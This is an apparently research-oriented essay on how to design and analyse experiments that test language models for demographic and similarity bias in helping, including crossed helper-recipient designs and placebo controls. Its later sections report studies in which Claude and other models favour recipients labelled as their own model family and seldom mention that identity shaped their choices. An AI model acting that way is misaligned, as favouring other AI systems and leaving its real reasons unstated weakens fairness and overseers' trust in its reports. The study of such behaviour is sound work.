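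The applications assigned to Black names were weaker. Under the original instructions, they averaged 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for those assigned to white names. With one of the new wordings, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording on the racial gap fell to −0.01. A repeat in which every application appeared equally often with each group also showed no effect.

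An experimenter can catch this mistake before sending anything by counting how often each name appears with each paraphrase and scenario. The order of the calls should also be random. Facchini ran calls in blocks, and in one run GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite universities rose from 0.27 standard deviations in the first half to 0.42 in the second. That change was not significant after correction for multiple testing, but if all the messages signed Emily had come first, a similar drift would have looked like an effect of the name.

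### How large must a dialect effect be?

A dialect test has to change the wording of the request, which may alter the answer even when the new wording carries no information about the writer. We can therefore learn little from the difference between the answers to a standard English request and its AAVE version until we know how much the answers vary between standard English paraphrases of that request.

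The tenant's original message had 24 words. So do these two rewordings:

> My landlord calls me at work. He isn't answering my questions, and he says he's going to keep my deposit. What should I do?

> My landlord calls me at work. Says he's gonna keep my deposit, and he's not answering any of my questions. What should I do?

The first rewording changes only the order of the facts. The second is less formal, so it also helps show whether AAVE has an effect beyond that of casual writing. The rewordings should match the AAVE versions in length and reading level. Tonneau and colleagues warned that the usual reading-level formulas may underestimate the complexity of AAVE, so native speakers could instead rate how hard each version is to follow.

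Suppose that 20 standard English rewordings receive average help scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, after enough calls to make each average precise. A single AAVE version scores 5 points below their overall average. About one in ten ordinary rewordings would land at least that far from it, so the result is weak evidence of a dialect effect. If 20 different AAVE versions average 5 points lower and vary by the same amount, the standard error of the gap is

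3 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.95,

and the gap is more than five standard errors from zero.

A single AAVE translation must therefore differ from standard English by clearly more than ordinary rewordings differ from one another. With many translations, a gap smaller than that spread can still be real, but it means dialect matters less than ordinary word choice. The experimenter should report the spread next to the gap so readers can compare them.

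Measuring the spread between wordings properly requires repeated calls for each wording. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) compares models' ethical decisions across logically equivalent prompts with different syntax. It uses 30 separate calls for each combination of model, scenario and wording, for a total of 39,975 usable decisions. With only one call per wording, variation between calls would add to the differences between wordings and make the baseline look too wide.

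### Filler and placebo cues

Adding a label or conversation history makes the prompt longer. Neutral text of the same length can control for this, which Standard English rewordings can't do. If the neutral text changes the amount of help as much as the cue does, the cue's effect probably has little to do with the recipient's identity.

Morla and colleagues included a control for prompt length in AgentFairBench. One condition added a 101-character instruction to reason step by step before deciding. The control added 107 characters without asking for reasoning. In the main model, differences between the groups were about as large relative to ordinary variation in both conditions, so prompt length did not seem to matter.

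But the control was not really neutral, because it included the instruction to "apply the stated criteria uniformly", which could itself reduce differences between groups. Neutral filler is also hard to write for a helping test. Even "I'm typing this on my lunch break" suggests that the tenant has a job, so filler needs the same ratings for need, class and competence as any other cue.

A placebo cue looks like the real manipulation but doesn't change the target attribute. An experimenter could randomly divide 30 white names into two sets of 15 and compare how much help the model gives each set. Any gap must come from chance or from quirks of the names. Repeating the division many times shows how large such gaps usually are. If the gap between Black and white names falls well within that range, it is not convincing evidence that race affects the model's help.

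Vohra and Ravikiran also ran placebo comparisons. In some of their rankings, all four applicants had names from the same racial and gender group, and the researchers divided them into artificial groups to estimate how often the method would produce a false positive. A helping test could also borrow their hobby comparison and vary whether the tenant mentions chess or gardening, as long as the two hobbies don't suggest different levels of need.

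### Could the test have found a gap?

Placebo cues guard against finding an effect that isn't there. To guard against missing a real effect, the experimenter can plant one by adding a known gap to the data and checking whether the analysis recovers it. This tests the researcher's own method, whereas Priest's edits to the facts of complaints tested whether the models would respond to a relevant change.

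Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of four sizes in their medical rankings.

| Planted gap, in rank positions | Recovered gap | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method clearly detected the two larger gaps. Its estimates of the smaller ones were close to the true values, but their intervals included zero. The disputed gap in this case was about 0.07 positions, so the method would probably not have detected it from these medical rankings.

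Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, which gave ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, the gap between Black and white applicants differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between ratings and rankings, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's. Black applicants' hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' on the five-point scale. This was about half the advantage Lukk reported, and it was not significant after correction.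 Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties in their rankings, so a reversal could still occur when a model must rank one applicant above another.

The order of the applicants had a clearer effect than any demographic attribute. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic difference. Position may matter at least as much as demographics, but the data could not establish that it matters more. Position did not distort the comparisons between races, because each race appeared in each position equally often.

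Morla and colleagues also planted an effect. They took 25 points off the scores of Black women's names in simulated decisions and confirmed that their software reported a gap. That is a useful check for coding errors, but the largest gaps in their significant results were under 3 points, so it is little evidence of whether the test could detect effects of a realistic size. Their simulations of statistical power are more informative. With 24 profiles and two calls for each name-and-profile combination, the test would detect a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of call-to-call noise 98 per cent of the time, and a shift of 0.5 only 66 per cent of the time.

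For a helping test, the experimenter could take the real scores, subtract 3 points from the scores for a randomly chosen half of the names, and run the full analysis. Repeating this would show how often the analysis detects a 3-point gap, and therefore how strongly a non-significant result counts against a gap of that size.

### Comparing six groups with two runs

Tests with several groups can produce an apparent gap through arithmetic alone. Morla and colleagues used six groups and measured disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest scores for the same profile. In an earlier draft, they compared this range with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

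But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are from each other. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two scores differ by 1.128σ on average, while the range of six scores averages 2.534σ. Even if the model treats every group identically, the expected ratio is

2.534σ ÷ 1.128σ ≈ 2.25.

| Number of groups | Expected ratio with no real difference |
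|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.73 |

Almost all of the apparent disparity in the draft was therefore an artefact. The problem also affects yes-or-no decisions. If the model outputs yes 10 per cent of the time, a set of six decisions is 2.60 times as likely as a set of two to contain both a yes and a no.

The corrected method compares the spread of six scores with the spread that noise alone would produce in six scores. Of 40 sets of results, 32 exceeded the level expected from noise under the faulty comparison, but only 10 did under the corrected one. Most of those 10 came from a model whose answers varied so little between calls that the ratio was unreliable.

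Morla and colleagues also ran a test that shuffled the group labels within each profile. If the groups make no difference, the real labels should give results similar to the shuffled ones. The test used each group's average across profiles, because shuffling can't change a profile's highest and lowest scores. This test produced the four significant hiring results in which white men's names scored lowest. The highest and lowest groups differed by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. With only five names per group, however, the researchers could not separate an effect of the group from effects of the particular names.

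A helping test with many kinds of recipient has the same problem if it reports the gap between the most-helped and least-helped groups. Researchers can avoid this by choosing which two groups to compare before they see the results.

### The cost of matching

Matching names on class can weaken the signal of race, because people in Gaddis's survey recognised Black names less often when highly educated mothers tended to choose them (59.5 against 91.8 per cent). If recognising a recipient as Black changes help by 5 points and nothing else matters, the measured effect would be about 3.0 points for the less recognisable names and 4.6 for the more recognisable ones. Detecting the smaller effect with the same confidence would take about 2.4 times as many names and calls. Adding a distinctively Black surname can restore some of the signal, but the surname also needs checking for class.

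The experimenter could try to correct for this by dividing the observed gap by the recognition rate. But that assumes the model responds only to names it would identify correctly when asked, and a model's stated guesses are an unreliable guide to what affects its answers.

Matching also leaves fewer usable names. If only 10 of the 30 names per group remain, the standard error in the earlier example rises from 1.2 to 1.9, so a closer match can make the result less certain. The remaining names may also be unusual for their group. A name that suggests a well-off, middle-aged Black person, and is familiar and only one token long, may be a good experimental cue, but the result may not apply to most Black recipients.

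Some combinations of cues may not exist. Johfre found no name that suggested both old age and being Black, so matching elderly Black and white recipients by name may be impossible. The experimenter would then have to state the recipient's age, and the model might give it too much weight.

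## Can similarity be isolated by varying the helper or stating the similarity outright?

Even carefully matched names can differ in ways nobody has measured. An experimenter who varies the helper as well as the recipient can subtract the effects of many of those differences without knowing what they are. Suppose Lakisha gets more help than Emily because she seems poorer. Helpers with Black and white personas should both favour her for that reason, whereas a preference for similar recipients would lead the Black persona to favour Lakisha and the white persona to favour Emily.

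### The crossed design

In a crossed design, helpers from groups a and b each receive requests from recipients in both groups. Write help(a→b) for the average help that a helper from group a gives a recipient from group b, and suppose that each average is a simple sum:

help(a→a) = μ + g_a + r_a + s

help(a→b) = μ + g_a + r_b

help(b→a) = μ + g_b + r_a

help(b→b) = μ + g_b + r_b + s

Here μ is a baseline, and g is how generous a helper is to everyone. The term r is the advantage a group of recipients has with every helper, including the effects of apparent class, need, competence and prompt length. The term s is the extra help for a recipient who matches the helper.

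Comparing the two recipients of the same helper removes μ and g:

help(a→a) − help(a→b) = (r_a − r_b) + s

help(b→a) − help(b→b) = (r_a − r_b) − s

Subtracting one gap from the other then removes the recipients' fixed advantage:

[help(a→a) − help(a→b)] − [help(b→a) − help(b→b)] = 2s.

The table shows invented scores.

| | Recipient from a | Recipient from b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper from a | 60 | 50 | 10 |
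| Helper from b | 58 | 52 | 6 |

The helper from group a gives recipients from group a 10 points more than recipients from group b. The helper from group b also gives recipients from group a 6 points more, although they are dissimilar to it. Similarity raises the first gap by s and lowers the second by s, so 2s = 10 − 6 = 4, and the similarity effect is 2 points. The other 8 points are an advantage that recipients from group a have with both helpers. An experimenter who tested only the helper from group a would report all 10 points as a preference for similar recipients.

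Crossing need not reduce precision. Splitting a fixed number of calls over four cells instead of two makes each cell's average noisier, but the estimate of s uses all four, and its standard error from call-to-call noise is the same as that of the simple gap. Crossing also reduces the problem of having few names. Every name appears with both helpers, so any effect specific to "Lakisha" cancels along with the rest of r, provided that both helpers respond to the name alike.

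### When the subtraction fails

The calculation assumes the effects add up and both helpers read the cue the same way. Suppose similarity has no effect, but recipients from a seem needier. The helper from a gives them 8 extra points, and the helper from b, which responds less to apparent need, gives them 4. The formula still returns (8 − 4) ÷ 2 = 2, the same result as in the table.

A ceiling can cause the same problem. If the helper from b already gives everyone the maximum, its gap is zero whatever advantage the recipients have, so the subtraction removes nothing.

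The result is more convincing if each helper favours its own group. Two helpers that respond to need in the same direction, but with different strength, would still lean towards the same recipient, so that difference can't turn a preference for a into a preference for b. The preference could still reverse if the helpers read the cue differently. Models can disagree about the status a name suggests, as the ratings by Morla and colleagues showed, so two different models may not make good counterparts. Using one model with two personas should keep the readings closer together, although the persona may change them.

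### Helpers with personas

Fixed effects of this kind occur when models play people. *From Single to Societal* (2025) reports experiments in which two agents with assigned personas tried to reach agreement. Agents agreed more with partners who shared their persona. But agents playing men or white people also adopted their partners' views more readily and were less persuasive themselves. A test with only one persona could mistake either pattern for an effect of similarity.

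In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) told a model that it was, for example, a white person. They then gave it a short account of something that had happened to another person, such as receiving job rejections, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly that person had felt the emotion involved. They varied the race, nationality or religion of both people in a fully crossed design, using 6,050 accounts.

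Hou and colleagues' gap score is the average for matching pairs minus the average for all other pairs, expressed in standard deviations of the averages in the grid. In a complete grid with one name per group, the unstandardized gap equals s averaged over every pair of groups, so fixed differences cancel. For race they cancel only approximately, because some racial groups had more names than others. In the table, each arrow goes from the result under the plain instruction "You are [identity]" to the result under a stricter instruction to stay faithful to the persona.

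| Model | Race | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 → 2.18 | 2.40 → 3.78 | 1.97 → 2.26 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.16 → 1.33 | 1.09 → 0.89 | 1.26 → 1.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 → 1.30 | 0.72 → 1.40 | 0.46 → 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 → 0.40 | 0.33 → −0.07 | −0.19 → −1.20 |

For race in the smaller Llama model, the gap of 1.73 standard deviations is very large, roughly 27 points on the original scale. The model also gave higher ratings overall when it played a white person, and lower ratings when the other person was Asian. A test of only one persona could not have separated these fixed effects from the effect of matching.

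These ratings measure perceived distress rather than help, but they suggest that a helper with a persona may see a similar recipient as needier. In the crossed design, a helper that responded only to perceived need would then give more to similar recipients, and the formula would produce a positive s. Similarity would be the cause, but it would work through perceived need. Rating need separately for every combination of helper and recipient would reveal this.

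### Preference or portrayal?

A model told to be a white American may be predicting how such a person would answer, biases included. Some of the results from Hou and colleagues look like this kind of portrayal. Llama 3.1 8B gave its lowest average rating among nationalities when it played a person from Palestine judging a person from Israel, and a Ukrainian persona judging a Russian gave a similar result. Stricter instructions to stay in character widened the gap in the two models where they had the clearest effect, but shrank or reversed it in the larger Llama model, so stricter role-play doesn't always increase bias.

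One check is to ask the model, without a persona, to predict how a white American would rate the same account. If the predictions match the ratings it gives in character, the persona test probably measured the model's beliefs about white Americans. That could still matter in practice, because some recipients could get less help when the model adopts that persona. But the result would be weak evidence of how the model treats people without a persona.

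*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained to read a persona's preferences from a model's internal activity. When the researchers applied a probe to another persona, its predictions stayed tilted towards the persona it was trained on, in all 30 pairs they tested. The tilt remained after they accounted for the other persona's own preferences (correlation 0.67). This also suggests caution in generalising from personas, since a bias found under one persona may belong largely to that persona.

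Researchers can also vary the degree of similarity. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write variants of detailed personas at six levels of similarity to the original. An agent with the original persona answered a multiple-choice question, then was shown two other agents' arguments for different wrong answers. Agents whose first answer was correct switched to the more similar agent's answer more often than to the less similar agent's. This preference grew as the gap in similarity between the two agents widened, and came close to zero when the researchers hid the personas.

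Hiding the personas shows that the descriptions caused the difference, but not that similarity did. A persona written to be as unlike the original as possible might also seem odd or less competent. Lei and colleagues could address this with a crossed design, in which each generated persona is also paired with a second agent that it does resemble. They also measured whether an agent adopted an answer, not whether it helped someone.

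### Five models as helpers and recipients

When the recipient is another AI system, a model can resemble it without a persona. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models show regard for one another's welfare, defined as considering possible benefits and harms to another for its own sake. GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each served as both helper and recipient. The research came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and its fellows programme.

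In one of the seven settings, the helper managed another agent that was fixing a software bug, and an automated reviewer insulted that agent. The researchers recorded whether the manager comforted the agent. In three others, the helper could give up its own computing jobs, testing capacity or purchasing budget to an agent that had none. In a fifth, the helper monitored a conversation and could step in when one agent abused another. The table compares cells in which helper and recipient were the same model with all other cells. As in the emotion study, the difference is the crossed estimate averaged over every pair.

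| Measure of help | Same model | Different models | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing jobs given up | 16.3% | 23.3% | −7.0 | 0.10 |
| Gave testing capacity | 83.0% | 80.0% | +3.0 | 0.48 |
| Gave purchasing budget | 13.5% | 11.5% | +2.0 | 0.73 |
| Comforted the agent | 37.0% | 32.0% | +5.0 | 0.62 |
| Stepped in to stop abuse | 63.3% | 60.8% | +2.5 | 0.59 |

These results show no general tendency for models to favour recipients from their own family. But an average over five helpers can hide opposite preferences, and Cassel and colleagues found that the helpers differed. Averaged over all settings, Claude showed regard for recipients from its own family 48 per cent of the time and for others 36 per cent of the time. Gemini also favoured its own family, while Grok treated Grok recipients worse than it treated other recipients.

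These comparisons within one helper's results are the naive gap again. Take the rates at which Claude and Gemini comforted each other:

| | Claude recipient | Gemini recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude as manager | 70% | 90% |
| Gemini as manager | 35% | 85% |

Judged alone, Gemini seems to favour its own kind by 50 points, and Claude seems to disfavour its own by 20. The crossed formula gives

[70 − 90] − [35 − 85] = 30,

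so s is 15 points, and Gemini recipients have a fixed advantage of 35. They may simply have expressed more distress. With 20 episodes in each cell, the standard error of s is about 9 points, so even the remaining 15 could be chance.

Grok's apparent bias against itself shrinks in a similar way. It gave up 3.7 per cent of its computing jobs to another Grok and 29.8 per cent to Kimi, a gap of 26 points. Kimi also gave Grok much less than it gave another Kimi, 2.9 against 13.9 per cent. The formula reduces the gap to about 8 points. Grok recipients probably received less because they asked for resources in only 23 per cent of runs, while the other models asked in at least 86 per cent. Grok also gave about twice as much as Kimi overall, so it could reduce its giving by more when a recipient didn't ask, which may explain the remaining 8 points.

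Claude's preference is harder to explain away. It gave testing capacity to another Claude in 75 per cent of sessions and to the other four models in 26 per cent. But the crossed design can't confirm the size of this preference, because the other helpers gave to almost everyone. GPT-5.5, for example, gave to Claude and to another GPT-5.5 every time, so its gap of zero may only be a ceiling effect. Claude also showed no clear preference for its own family in two of the seven settings, and its preference in the monitoring task did not replicate.

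### Changing the label without changing the model

The recipients in most of these settings were working models, which made requests in their own ways. Claude might have favoured Claude recipients because of their name or because they argued well. In the purchasing task, Cassel and colleagues therefore varied both the recipient's actual model and the name that Claude saw, with 80 sessions for each combination.

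| Recipient's actual model | Name shown to Claude | Claude gave funds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 26.3% |

Claude gave funds 51 per cent of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus, and 15 per cent of the time to Opus labelled as GPT-5.5. Averaged over the actual models, the Claude label raised giving from 20.6 to 55.0 per cent, while the actual model made no detectable difference. This is strong evidence that Claude was responding to the label and not to something recognisable in another Claude's messages.

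The experiment still had only one helper, and Claude always appeared under its own name. If every model favored recipients called Opus when giving funds, perhaps because of Opus's reputation, the experiment would produce the same table. To isolate similarity, an experimenter also needs to vary which model the helper identifies as.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) varied the identity that a model was told it had, although it measured preferences rather than help. Some models don't reliably identify themselves correctly when a researcher uses them without a developer's instructions. In a word-association task without such instructions, GPT-4o matched good words with GPT and bad words with Gemini 52.7 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The figure rose to 94.3 per cent when GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.2 per cent when it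 was told it was Gemini.

Lehr and colleagues then had models evaluate job candidates who praised one AI model over another, and products powered by one of those models. The table shows Gemini 2.0 Flash's safety ratings, on a seven-point scale, for two versions of a medical chatbot.

| Identity in the instructions | Gemini-powered chatbot | Claude-powered chatbot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.96 | 4.10 | −0.14 |
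| Claude | 3.72 | 4.09 | −0.38 |

Under its true identity, the model rated the rival's chatbot as safer, so the naive gap suggests a bias against itself. The crossed estimate is (−0.14 + 0.38) ÷ 2 = 0.12 points in favour of whichever chatbot matched the assigned identity. The Claude-powered version also had a fixed advantage of about 0.26 points. The matching effect was statistically clear in 11 of the 12 versions of the experiments.

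This design suits a helping test because the two helpers are the same model with one sentence changed, which makes it more plausible that they interpret the cue alike. It doesn't show whether the model is playing a role. Lehr and colleagues argue that it isn't, because instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference. But a model can play someone who claims to be neutral and still favours themselves. Instructions also worked better in a study by Lei and colleagues, where telling persona agents to judge arguments only on their logic was the most effective of three remedies. The models in the chatbot experiment are old by 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the crossed version with resources to give away.

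### Distress, cost and size

A preference for similar recipients doesn't rule out concern. Cassel and colleagues let Claude either continue its task or abandon it to help another agent, whose message expressed one of five levels of distress. Claude kept working when the distress was moderate or lower and almost always helped when it was high. A helper that responds to need should behave this way, but a learned reaction to distressed wording could produce the same behavior.

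When Claude acted as a conversation monitor, whether it helped also depended on how many other conversations would go unreviewed as a result. It always stepped in when that number was below three, and did so less often as the number grew to 200. But this result covers only the three of six conversations in which the number made a difference, so it may overstate how consistently Claude weighs such tradeoffs.

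The results on size are more ambiguous. Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to build potentially distressing experiments on 66 open-weight models. Claude expressed more concern for models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with a rank correlation of 0.86. Once size was taken into account, scores on a test of general knowledge did not help predict Claude's concern. Claude may treat size as a sign that a model could have experiences that matter morally, but larger models are also more like Claude, so size could be another cue of similarity.

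Distress and identity varied in separate experiments, so we can't compare their influence or test whether a preference for Claude disappears when another model is in serious trouble. Doing either would require the factorial test of need and similarity, with model labels in place of names.

Cassel and colleagues call what they measured only "apparent" welfare regard. A model might comfort an agent because it avoids distressing text, follows human manners or is trying to get the agent back to work. It might share resources because it assumes that both agents have the same goal. In some sessions, Claude described the other agent in its reasoning summaries as a copy of itself that it wasn't really competing with. Such help recalls the dispute about oneness in human helping, since the helper may not regard the recipient as separate.

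Asking the helper for its reasons wouldn't resolve this. In 510 transcripts with a Claude recipient, a judge model found that Claude acknowledged being influenced by the recipient's identity in 10.2 per cent, denied it in 2.7 per cent, and did not mention the identity in 70.6 per cent. The researchers could see only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

### Stating a similarity score

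An experimenter could avoid names and tell the helper how similar the other party is. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent before a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For example, the players might each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player then earns 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

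Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, with most of the change occurring at scores of up to 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when the score was 80 per cent, and it did not cooperate at higher scores. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose slowly and erratically with the score. Each figure comes from just ten answers.

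A preference for similar recipients could explain this behavior, but so could self-interest. Suppose a player takes the score p as the probability that the other will make the same choice, and otherwise expects the other to defect. Cooperating then yields 2p on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better whenever p is above 0.5. Philosophers disagree about whether a player should reason like this, since its choice doesn't cause the other player's choice, but a player who does can cooperate without caring what the other gets.

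The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. A judge model found that the reasoning regularly referred to maximising the model's own payoff and rarely to the total benefit to both players. It also found that the argument that similar players would choose alike became more common as the score rose. Stated reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, as Claude's omission of recipient identity shows, but here the payoffs alone provide a selfish reason for the models' choices.

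Some models also responded to scores that carried no information. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues warn that a score may work as a "persuasive label", much as people are more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday.

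A placebo score is therefore a useful control in a helping test. If "95 per cent similar, based on coin tosses" raises help as much as "95 per cent similar, based on past decisions", the model is probably responding to the word "similar" or the number. Tests also need to vary the wording, because some models cooperated less when the score described how different the players were instead of how similar.

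A helper's own rating of similarity is an unreliable substitute for a stated score. Kundu and colleagues showed models one another's answers and reasoning and asked them to rate how similar they were to each other. The ratings depended more on which model did the rating than on which model it rated. On a very difficult exam, models that often gave different answers still rated themselves as highly similar. If an experimenter used such ratings as a manipulation check, they might reflect the choice of rater more than the similarity of the pair.

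### What a model label carries

Model labels and similarity scores remove the social class, dialect and immigration history that a human name or message suggests, but they introduce other confounds, including trust, reputation, expected capability and the expectation that the helper and recipient will make the same decisions.

Trust is the hardest of these to separate from similarity. In the purchasing task, Claude sometimes cited sharing a model with the other agent as a reason to believe that agent's proposal. A helper with no preference for similar recipients may still give them more money because it trusts them to spend it well. Trust would matter less if the helper bought the items itself and they were guaranteed to reach the recipient.

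A real model's name also has a reputation, which an invented name can avoid. Lehr and colleagues repeated their word-association experiment with a fictional model called Kingo. Models preferred Kingo when told in their instructions that they were Kingo, so the effect doesn't require a reputation. Reputation could still have an influence when the names are real.

Claude rated agents labelled Opus and GPT-5.5 both at about 75 out of 100 in the purchasing task, so expected capability seems less likely to explain its giving. However, equal ratings don't prove equal expectations, as the checks on names showed. Showing the helper the same record of completed work under both labels would leave it less to assume.

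A helper's expectation that the recipient will decide as it does matters most when both have a choice to make. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which cooperation depended on whether the other player was expected to reason alike, not on whether it was the same model. In a one-way gift, such as the purchasing budget, the recipient has nothing to return, so the helper can't gain from a matching choice in that session. It may still expect copies of itself to follow a common policy of helping one another across sessions. Using a recipient that never has anything to give in any session, and telling the helper so, would weaken that reason to help.
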